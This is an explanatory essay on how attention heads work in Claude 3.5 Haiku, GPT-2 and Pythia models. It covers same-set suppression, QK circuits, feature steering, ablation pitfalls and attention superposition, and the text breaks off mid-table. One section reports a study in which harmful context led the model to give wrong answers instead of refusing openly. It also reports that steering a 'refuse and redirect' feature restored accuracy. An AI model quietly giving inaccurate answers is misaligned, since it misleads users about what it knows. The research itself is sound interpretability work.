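When ordinary text doesn't contain the comparison needed to answer a question about a head, a researcher can write a prompt that does. Luger and colleagues did this for the last of their four heads, a middle-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they only partially understand. Given a list of cities followed by the name of a country, this head tends to attend from the country to a city outside it. They call the behaviour same-set suppression, because the head attends less between places that belong together.

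### From puzzling examples to a rule

This head's top query and key tokens are mostly places. The dataset examples showed attention between places and people, but the pairs made little sense. In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". Most basketball fans associate Jason Kidd with the Nets, so a head that connects teams with their players should have done the opposite. Kidd also spent a season with the Knicks, though, so the example isn't clean. In another text, the head attended from "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

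The researchers then typed their own sentences into HeadVis, each containing both related and unrelated words. From "Madrid", the head attended to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although of the two only Modrić played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to "Zambia", the only country in the list outside Europe.

A few hand-picked sentences can fit a guess by luck, so Luger and colleagues generated 185 more from the template "[five cities] are all cities in [country]". Only four of the five cities were in the named country, as in "Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Paris are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. A head that treated all five alike would do this about 20% of the time.

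The 98% figure shows how often the foreign city got the most attention, but not by how much. A foreign city with 2% of the attention counts the same as one with 80%, as long as no other city has more. The head could also be following either of two rules, avoiding cities related to the country or picking out the odd item in any list. Both rules predict the same attention here because the odd city in these sentences is always the unrelated one.

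### How the head reverses similarity

The next test used prompts without a list, which helps to separate the two rules. It compared countries and cities through the head's weights:

1. The researchers ran the model on "The country X" for each country and recorded the head's query vector.
2. They ran it on "The city X is well known" for each city and recorded the key vector.
3. They subtracted the average query from each country's query, and the average key from each city's key.
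4. They computed the cosine similarity between every country's query and every city's key.

| Pair | Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Country and its own cities | Residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country and its own cities | Query and key | −0.47 |
| Country and cities elsewhere | Query and key | +0.01 |

The subtraction isolates the part of the attention score that depends on the pairing. If $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the averages, and $q'$ and $k'$ are what remains of a particular query and key, the dot product is

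$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q' \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k' + q' \cdot k'$$

For a given country, the first two terms are the same whichever city the country attends to. The third can be larger for one city than another, but the difference is the same for every country. Only the last term depends on whether the city and the country belong together, and the cosine similarities in the table describe this term.

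A mean of −0.47 is far from what chance would produce. Cosine similarities between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.13 in 64 dimensions and 0.09 in 128, the usual sizes for a head. The +0.01 is less informative, because the subtraction makes the countries' queries add up to zero. If a city's key points away from its own country's query, it has to point slightly towards the other queries on average. With 48 countries and queries of equal length, a similarity of −0.47 with one country's query means the average for the other 47 must be +0.01.

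The related pairs start out similar in the residual stream, and the head's matrices reverse the sign. To see how a matrix can do this, suppose the residual stream has one direction for "place" and one for "French", and

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

"France" and the French cities all have the vector (1, 1), and "Osaka" has (1, 0). Without the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score from "France" is 4 − 3 = 1 to a French city and 4 to "Osaka". The table includes an attention sink at the first token with a score of 2 and omits all other tokens.

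| Key token | Score | Share with "Osaka" in the list | Share with a fifth French city instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Osaka" | 4 | 0.75 | – |
| Each French city | 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| First token | 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

In this example, "France" has a raised attention score for all places, and most of that increase is cancelled for French ones. Nothing raises the score for foreign cities in particular. The measured geometry suggests that the real head works in a similar way, since the pairing contributes almost nothing when the city is in another country. "Suppression" therefore describes the behaviour better than "odd-one-out detection".

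The −3 in this matrix is a negative eigenvalue, which means that two tokens with a shared component in that direction get a lower score. *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, a post about head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, explains a related behaviour with negative eigenvalues. In that head, "cat" attends to "dog" and "red" attends to "green", but no token attends to itself or to another copy of the same word. If nothing else in the text belongs to the same category, the head falls back on the first token. When a token's vector $x$ meets itself, only the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ affects the score, which is

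$$x^T W_{\text{sym}}\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (p_i^T x)^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues and the $p_i$ their directions. The squares can't be negative, so only a negative eigenvalue can lower the sum. In this head, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative. That count proves little, because about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix are negative too. Better evidence came from shrinking the negative eigenvalues, which made tokens attend to themselves more while the categories stayed intact.

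Claude 3.5 Haiku has other heads that respond to a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One group of heads, the "concordance heads", attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was yellow, and a different group, the "discordance heads", did so when it was red. In the discordance heads, features for "red" and "banana" together raised the attention score, while features for "yellow" and "banana" lowered it. The eigenvalues of these heads' QK matrices also skewed negative. The same two groups distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

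The discordance heads write features for "discordant statement", which help the model answer "No". Luger and colleagues report nothing comparable about the same-set head's output, so its purpose is unknown. Its QK circuit resembles theirs, but that is weak evidence that it also marks things that don't fit. Many heads favor related pairs instead. For example, Lee and colleagues found that queries and keys for the same category align in the Llama 3.1 8B heads that pick out items of a requested category.

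### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

The city sentences did not explain the attention from "Ivory" to "a", since "a" isn't a place. QK attribution showed that the feature pair contributing most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it.

If same-set suppression was responsible, a Zambian name in place of "Ivory Coast" should lose the attention. The researchers made this replacement, then tried the other African countries:

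| Name in the text | Attention share from the name to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Only the name changed, so the drop must come from it. The share is also low for Lusaka, so the effect doesn't depend on the word "Zambia". But the median of 0.27 means that at least half of the other countries gave "a" less than a third of the attention that Ivory Coast did. Same-set suppression explains the low shares for Zambia and Lusaka, but not the high share for Ivory Coast. That share may be high partly because the HeadVis ranking favours texts whose wording happens to produce an extreme value.

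The researchers still had to explain how a Zambian feature became active at "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They used the internal version of HeadVis to rank all heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads.

Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement K-composition. An earlier head writes information at a token, and a later head uses it as part of that token's key. If $x_c$ is the vector at "chikumbuso" when the earlier head reads it, and $A_{ac}$ is that head's attention share from "a" to "chikumbuso", then the earlier head adds

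$$A_{ac}\; x_q^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\, x_c$$

to the later head's dot product between "Ivory" and "a", where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Induction heads depend on K-composition too, with a previous-token head as the earlier one. In Q-composition, the earlier head writes at the query token and so changes what the later head matches. In V-composition, the later head passes on content that the earlier one has moved, which has no effect on where the later head attends.

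Elhage and colleagues also measured K-composition from the weights alone, with the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}$$

from which they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. This gives one number for each pair of heads, and it can show which heads are well placed to work together. It can't show which pair mattered in a particular text, whereas the HeadVis ranking starts from the text. The ranking has its own gap, because a head can attend to "chikumbuso" and write Zambian features without being the main source of them at "a". Blocking its output there and measuring the attention from "Ivory" again would test this directly, but that requires an intervention inside the model.

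Words like "a" often carry information about the rest of a text. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed articles, commas and other minor tokens from prompts. Language models consistently did worse on two benchmarks, even when the removed tokens were irrelevant to the task. A possible reason, hypothesized in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), is that common words with little meaning of their own absorb information from their context, which lets them contribute more to the output.

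### How far the templates reach

Luger and colleagues then went back to the dataset examples to look for this rule, but it was harder to recognise there than the line-width head's three behaviours had been. Some examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places that all belonged to the same region, with no odd one out. Many were hard to classify either way. They concluded that same-set suppression is only part of what the head does with places.

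The 98% is the rule's success rate on sentences written to test it, and nobody has measured what share of this head's attention on ordinary text the rule covers. The figure therefore isn't comparable to the 76.9% that McDougall and colleagues measured on ordinary text for the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small.

The direction of attention also differs between the two experiments. In the city sentences, the country attends to the city that doesn't fit, whereas in the Zambian text, the country that doesn't fit attends to a token associated with the main topic. This doesn't surprise Luger and colleagues, who regard the city sentences as one narrow case of a broader behaviour. Word order could also account for it. A head can only attend backwards, and the template always puts the country last. If the head responds to any two places that don't belong together, whichever comes later will attend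 to the earlier one. A template with the country first, such as "France has the cities Lyon, Nice, Osaka and Lille", would test this. If the explanation is right, "Osaka" should attend to "France" more than "Nice" does.

Controlled prompts work best for testing whether one particular change matters. They can also cover cases that browsing would miss, as the year sweep did for the line-width head. But a template holds fixed everything its writer didn't think to vary, and the model may process another wording differently.

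In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) showed how large this effect can be. They studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "the book on the table". For each sentence, they scored every connection between the model's components by its importance and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, they used a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence to change the model's processing of another, which made the model favour singular verbs. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because there are endless ways to phrase it.

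*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for the same kind of grammar. The researchers recorded a circuit's activations on sentences from one template and inserted them into sentences from another template whose subject differed in number. This transfer between templates controlled the verb about as well as a transfer within a single template. With held-out verbs, it still moved the model's preference 85% of the way to its natural value. The exception was the "SIMPLE" template, whose activations did not work well in the other templates, although theirs worked in it.

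These findings may be compatible, since two templates can rank connections differently and still rely on some of the same components. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that when models had to name the person who receives an object, they used the same components in every language, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The same-set head might use different features to suppress related cities in a French sentence, or it might not suppress them at all.

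A broader set of prompts would show more than another thousand sentences from the same template. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* is a useful example. After choosing 79 heads on one task, the researchers examined the heads' attention on several other kinds of prompt, including negated criteria, logical deduction and finding the odd one out. The heads still focused on the items that met the criterion. For the same-set head, the prompts could include players and teams or rivers and countries, with the unrelated item in each position in turn. They should also include lists in which everything belongs together, because the current rule fails to explain the head's attention between places in one region.

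## Intervening inside the model

A controlled prompt can show what makes a head attend to a token, but not whether that attention affects the model's prediction. Later layers might not use anything the same-set head writes. To test this, researchers have to change a head or its inputs while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Luger and colleagues report no such experiment on any of their four heads. They changed the text, as in the year sweep and the country swaps, and recorded where the heads attended. The closest evidence comes from two earlier Anthropic studies of the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers steered features inside groups of heads.

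### Attention as an explanation

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output. At the time, many language models were recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, which gave each word a weight. Papers often coloured words by weight and treated those with the highest weights as the reason for the model's answer.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two implications of this reading. The first is that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the model's prediction changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation with that measure averaged only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. Agreement was much better in simpler models that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement, because it mixes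 information between words before the attention layer.

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to lead to different predictions. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They kept the rest of the model fixed and found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. One exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing its attention usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to determine the diagnosis.

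Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second test. A trained model computes its attention weights, so inserted weights may be ones the model could never produce. Searching separately for each text also makes alternative weights too easy to find, because the average film review has 179 tokens and many different weightings of 179 vectors will give the same single number. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

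Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention. This worked, but the new weights were worse guides to which words matter. On film reviews, a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. So the original weights contained information about the words, even though other weights could produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the dispute depends on whether an explanation only has to be plausible to a reader or also has to be faithful to what the model did.

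Neither paper tested transformers, but a middle-layer head also attends to vectors that mix information from many tokens. Transformers have many heads, so changing one head's attention may make little difference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how such doubts led researchers to change heads directly instead of only looking at their attention.

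### Steering features inside the heads

The two main ways to intervene are ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with a neutral value, and steering, which makes a feature stronger or weaker. Steering can be very selective. Suppose we multiply the activation $g_j$ of a key feature by $\alpha$, but only where one head's QK circuit reads it. The dot product of query and key then changes by

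$$(\alpha - 1)\; g_j\; x_q^T W_{QK}\, d_j$$

Scaling a feature by $\alpha$ changes the attention score by $(\alpha - 1)$ times the feature's total QK attribution, so the attribution already predicts this change. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its effect. The experiment also shows the effect on the model's prediction.

Kamath and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind in their July 2025 study, after using attributions to choose the heads and features:

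| Text | Change | Original prediction | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt Sally ... Aunt" | Remove "name of aunt/uncle" from the keys at "Sally" | "Sally" | Generic names for aunts |
| "The opposite of 'petit' is", in French | Weaken "opposite" in the queries | "grand" | "petit" and synonyms such as "faible" |
| The World War II question | Weaken "correct answer" on option B and add it to A or C | B | A different option |
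| "The color of a banana is yellow?" | Weaken "yellow" and add "red" in the queries | Yes | No |

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the OV circuits could still read everything at "Sally". The intervention removed only one feature's contribution to the attention scores there, yet induction stopped completely. Attributions had shown that these heads also attended to "Sally" simply because it was a name, but this evidently wasn't enough without the other feature. A feature that supplies only part of an attention score can therefore decide the prediction.

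The banana experiment involved the concordance and discordance heads, which check whether a statement's parts fit together. These heads seemed to compare "banana" with the stated colour directly. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour before making the comparison, but they found no clear evidence of this. After the steering, the concordance heads attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more to it. Moderate steering was enough to change the answer.

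Scaling up the output of a single one of these heads could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads might check different aspects of a statement, all of which must be right, while one discordance head can be enough for the model to reject it. For example, a person can tell that 24 × 4 = 1023331 is false from the size of the answer alone. The asymmetry could also have a more mundane cause, such as a general tendency to answer "No" when the model's internal state is unusual.

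These results show that the features can control the output through the heads' attention. However, they are demonstrations on individual prompts and don't include a success rate across many prompts. Amplifying a head also shows its effect only at that strength, which may be larger than its normal effect.

### Wrong answers to harmful questions

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study that used a larger set of 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

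That is about what guessing would give. A model that always recognised the right answer and avoided it would score close to zero. The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The harmful context might change which answer the model represents as correct. But the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, though weaker overall.
2. The heads might still select the right answer, with a later layer reversing the choice. But the heads no longer attended reliably to the right option.
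3. Features related to refusal might interfere with the heads' attention. The evidence supported this explanation.

The researchers called one feature at the query token "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selection heads, this feature interacted negatively with "harm detection" features at the key tokens. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with "correct answer" itself.

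When the researchers steered the "refuse and redirect" feature negatively, accuracy rose to 93%. They got the same result by steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The second result is the strongest part of the evidence because it shows that much of the feature's effect comes through attention.

The role of the "harm detection" features is less clear. Suppose "correct answer" adds 3 to the right option's attention score, and the interaction with harm features subtracts 4 from both options. The right option still scores 3 points higher than it would otherwise relative to the wrong one, so the softmax gives the same ratio of attention as before. For the right option to fall behind, the harm features must lower its score more than the wrong option's (by over 3 points in this example), presumably because the right answer would help the user do harm.

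In one experiment, strengthening the "harm detection" feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but weakening it on the right option did not consistently help. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and layers, so weakening one feature leaves the others in place. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the residual stream that the dictionary doesn't capture.

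Before its training as an assistant, the model answered every question correctly, even with the harmful statements. That training could have created the mechanism or extended an existing one. The researchers found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. They presented the whole study as preliminary.

### Other heads compensate

To stop induction in the "Aunt Sally" text, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspected that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it instead. To check this, they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering. They then needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

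*The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this behaviour after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. In that study, removing one attention layer made another layer compensate. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which might be expected to encourage such compensation because it switches off random parts of a network during training.

Compensation makes ablation results hard to interpret, because the change in the output combines the damage with the rest of the model's response. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Their measure was the margin between the logits (the model's raw scores before the final softmax) of the right name and the wrong one. They removed heads that retrieve the right name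 and split the fall in the margin, $H$, as follows:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads. $R$ is the gain from copy-suppression heads, which push down the predicted name less when the prediction is weaker. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling the final vector.

In six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data, compensation was weaker at larger sizes. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, more than made up for the loss, and its margin rose by about 0.05 logits. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the margin fell by about 0.38 logits. Part of the reason is that copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to release.

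Gupta and colleagues also ran a test much like Anthropic's freezing experiment. They kept the most responsive heads at their normal output and measured the loss again. The table gives their results in logits for three of the models.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss when other heads respond | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with copy-suppression heads held too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
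| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The backup heads still protected the largest model, since holding them raised the loss by 0.30. But the net change in its attention heads' direct contributions was only 0.07. Changes in opposite directions may partly cancel, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this. In the two larger models shown, the loss with everything held is greater than the contribution removed, because holding a head also affects the layers after it, so even this method doesn't isolate the damage perfectly.

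*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that heads described with words such as "backup" and "repair" were working all along, not only after other heads failed. Copy-suppression heads are a simple example. When a prediction is weakened, they suppress it less, so the output recovers somewhat even though the rule they apply hasn't changed.

To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict, then varied the signal from these neurons gradually. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its counterpart with the opposite answer, setting it to $v$ gives a "dose" of

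$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. If compensation switched on only after serious damage, a later component's contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, it mostly followed a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

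$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the component supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Seven of ten heads in GPT-2 small's John-and-Mary circuit also fitted the line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but it comes mainly from one task. The researchers also chose components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

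Anthropic's freezing experiment is consistent with both explanations, since freezing a head's attention would block both a backup that switches on and a response that was already present. One could tell them apart in Claude 3.5 Haiku by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" feature in small steps and checking whether the later heads respond gradually.

### What removing a head can prove

The dose formula also shows why the method of ablation matters. If a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 5, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. This pushes the signal five times as far towards "false" as a real false statement does, though researchers might think they had only deleted it.

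Replacing a head's output with its average, called mean ablation, avoids some of this, but it removes only the part of the output that varies between texts. Zero ablation also removes the average, which is the same for every text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when their output is removed completely.

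*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports a more basic problem in existing ablation code. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after the attention layer's last multiplication, which had already mixed contributions from all the heads into every entry. On a copying task, the effects it measured were almost unrelated to those from a correct ablation (correlation 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

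Even a correct ablation can miss an effect if the measure is too coarse. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. It got none of a set of sums right, so its accuracy there could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. He picked the five heads with the largest effects on half the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for other heads in the same layers.

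This shows that the heads matter for the task, but not that they do the copying. The task was a simple form of induction, and three of the five heads were in the first layer, where a head can't be an induction head. These heads may supply information that induction heads need, or the model may need them for almost any text. Huang checked whether removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic. The first result suggested that it did, but in a larger test, removing randomly chosen heads produced at least as large a difference 27% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference was clear.

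A small effect is also hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little even though removing both does a lot of damage.

Polysemantic heads are also hard to study by ablation, because it removes all of a head's behaviours together. Ablating the line-width head could affect behaviours involving years, long words and line breaks, whereas steering can target just one. For the rhyming head, researchers could remove the "ee" feature only from its keys and see whether the model still predicts a newline after "gleam". They would need to run this test once with the other heads free to change and once with them frozen, and compare the results with removing an unrelated feature of similar strength.

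## Arguments about whether one head is the right unit

Ablation results are easiest to interpret when a head does only one thing and does it alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that many heads don't work this way. They study heads as stand-ins for "attentional features", their name for better units that nobody has found yet. Each attentional feature would carry out exactly one behaviour, and together they would reproduce the output of the attention layer.

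This plan follows an approach used on MLP layers. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer with a much larger set of neurons, most of them easier to interpret than the originals. Because a transcoder has the same architecture as the layer, it could in principle compute its output the same way, though Luger and colleagues note that this assumption sometimes fails. They likewise expect attentional features to look roughly like heads, perhaps with a different number of dimensions or a modified softmax. If the new units looked nothing like heads, it would be harder to show that they describe the model's own computation. Luger and colleagues guess that the line-width head would become three attentional features and the answer-selection head would become one.

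### Several behaviours in one head

When a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, researchers usually attribute this to superposition. Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, because it can write in many directions. In an invented example with a two-dimensional residual stream, a neuron always writes a multiple of (1, 1), while the direction of a head's output depends on the token it attends to.

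| Text | Head writes | Neuron writes |
|---|---|---|
| A year | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| A line end | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |

A later component can detect years from the first entry of the head's output and line ends from the second, but it can't distinguish the two using the neuron's output. Suppose we add a second neuron that writes multiples of (1, −1) and is active on line ends and French words. Together, the two neurons write (3, 3) for a year, (6, 0) for a line end and (3, −3) for a French word. The component can now distinguish all three, but only by combining the neurons' outputs. Representing more meanings than there are neurons in this way is called superposition.

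A head can also have too few dimensions to keep its behaviours separate. If the head in the table also wrote (2, 2) for long words, that output would overlap with the other two. But a real head has more than enough dimensions for three behaviours.

In January 2024, Anthropic described exceptions to the claim about neurons. In a one-layer model trained to have few active neurons, one neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases such as "many of". The model separated these cases without other neurons, by combining this neuron's output with what was already in the residual stream. A second model could not do this because the researchers had cut the path around the MLP layer, so it used the strength of the activation instead. One of its neurons activated weakly on personal pronouns, after which the model predicted words like "was", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", after which it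 predicted "acy".

A neuron's activation strength can separate more than two meanings. If its activation $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 for three different meanings, the model can give three next tokens the scores $(x,\ 3x-3,\ 5x-8)$. The scores are then (1, 0, −3), (2, 3, 2) and (3, 6, 7), so a different token scores highest each time. Both models had unusual training, so such neurons may be rare in ordinary models. But they show that a polysemantic neuron's activation can sometimes separate its meanings without help from other neurons.

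In Luger and colleagues' proposed test of the line-width head, the outputs of three new single-behaviour heads would have to add up to the original:

$$\sum_{k} A_{qk}\, W_O W_V x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{m=1}^{3} \sum_{k} A^{(m)}_{qk}\, W_O^{(m)} W_V^{(m)} x_k$$

Each new head would have its own softmax, so it would need somewhere harmless to attend when its behaviour doesn't apply, such as an attention sink from which it copies almost nothing. The split should be easier because each behaviour occurs on a different kind of query token (a three-digit ending, the last piece of a long word or a newline), so the new heads would rarely be active together.

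A successful split would confirm that the head is polysemantic, but it would not rule out superposition. To rule it out, researchers would have to check whether other heads carry out part of the same behaviours, and whether later layers can distinguish the three behaviours using only this head's output. The separate clusters in the head's outputs suggest that later layers can. Luger and colleagues have not determined which kind of polysemanticity this head has.

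### One behaviour across several heads

In attention superposition, one attention behaviour is spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs, but wrote in May 2026 that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would count a behaviour as an example if it is hard to interpret in any single head but emerges from a few heads that collectively attend between tokens. The heads that count characters for line breaks don't qualify because each is interpretable by itself, although they produce an accurate count only together.

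Luger and colleagues would also like to find an attention-head equivalent of a feature for Hebrew text that earlier work found among neurons. Many heads would share a behaviour through their weak attention, while each would seem to do something else when it attends strongly. HeadVis is poorly suited to this search because it ranks texts by their largest attention share and its saved files usually omit small shares.

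Anthropic had sounded more confident a year earlier. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, three of whom later worked on HeadVis, reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". They trained a substitute for an attention layer, and each unit in the substitute could draw on several heads. When they restricted each unit to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. The restricted units also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

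This is good evidence that behaviours extend over several heads, but the 2026 criterion requires more. If a layer has several similar induction heads, a unit that can use only one of them will do worse, even though each head is easy to interpret. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts and found that the parts in attention layers typically span several heads. This finding also leaves open whether the individual heads are hard to interpret.

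Most of what researchers know about how attention superposition might work comes from toy models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain "skip-trigrams" were especially common. In a skip-trigram, the next token depends on the current token and an earlier one. For example, if 0 occurred earlier, a current token of 1 is followed by 4, and a current token of 2 is followed by 5.

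One head can't learn both rules by attending to 0, for the same reason that a head attending to "keep" confuses "in mind" with "at bay". When the text contained more such rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule across at least two heads. Anthropic concluded that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) partly withdrew this example. The researchers had found that two heads are enough to learn many of these rules perfectly:

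| Text so far | Head 0 | Head 1 | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | Attends to 1 and promotes 4 | Attends to 0 and writes nothing | Promotes 4 |
| 0 … 2 | Attends to 2 and promotes 5 | Attends to 0 and writes nothing | Promotes 5 |
| 1, with no 0 | Attends to 1 and promotes 4 | Attends to 1 and suppresses 4 | None |

Head 0 makes a guess from the current token, and head 1 cancels it unless the token 0 has occurred. Trained models separate these roles less neatly, because each head implements some of the rules. But since the task divides naturally between two heads, the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. Someone who saw only head 0 would still infer the wrong rule, that 4 follows every 1.

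Anthropic's January 2024 model is a closer match to superposition in neurons. The researchers invented five attentional features, each with an attention pattern $A_i$ and an OV matrix $W_i$, and trained a model to squeeze them into two heads. The model learned two numbers for each feature, $m_i$, which set how much of it goes into each head. It used the same numbers to mix the patterns and the OV matrices, so the two heads together write

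$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i\, W_j\, x$$

Ideally, $m_i \cdot m_j$ would be 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so that each pattern moved only its own content. Five vectors in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so some patterns also move content that belongs to other features. Superposition appeared despite these errors when the OV matrices were sparse (mostly zeros), with the five vectors forming a regular arrangement like those in toy models of superposition in neurons. It tended not to appear when the OV matrices were dense.

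This model was given its attention patterns, whereas a real head computes them from queries and keys. Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear that any of the toy models captures something that happens in real heads. They would prefer to find a real example first, then build a toy model that reproduces it.

### The rank problem

Even the right units could be hard to understand. A transcoder feature has rank 1, but a head's score is a bilinear form, $x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k$, whose rank can be as high as $d_{\text{head}}$. $W_{QK}$ is always a sum of rank-1 matrices, but Luger and colleagues suspect that a sum of rank-1 heads, each with $d_{\text{head}} = 1$, can't approximate every real head well.

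The softmax is one reason. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary Jones" and "Aunt Sally", then breaks off after "Aunt Mary". A rank-2 head adds 4 to a key's score if the key follows "Mary", and another 4 if it belongs to an aunt's name. The table, which ignores all other tokens, compares this head with two rank-1 heads that each check one of these properties.

| Key token | Score in the rank-2 head | Share in the rank-2 head | Share in the "Mary" head | Share in the "aunt" head |
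|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | 8 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
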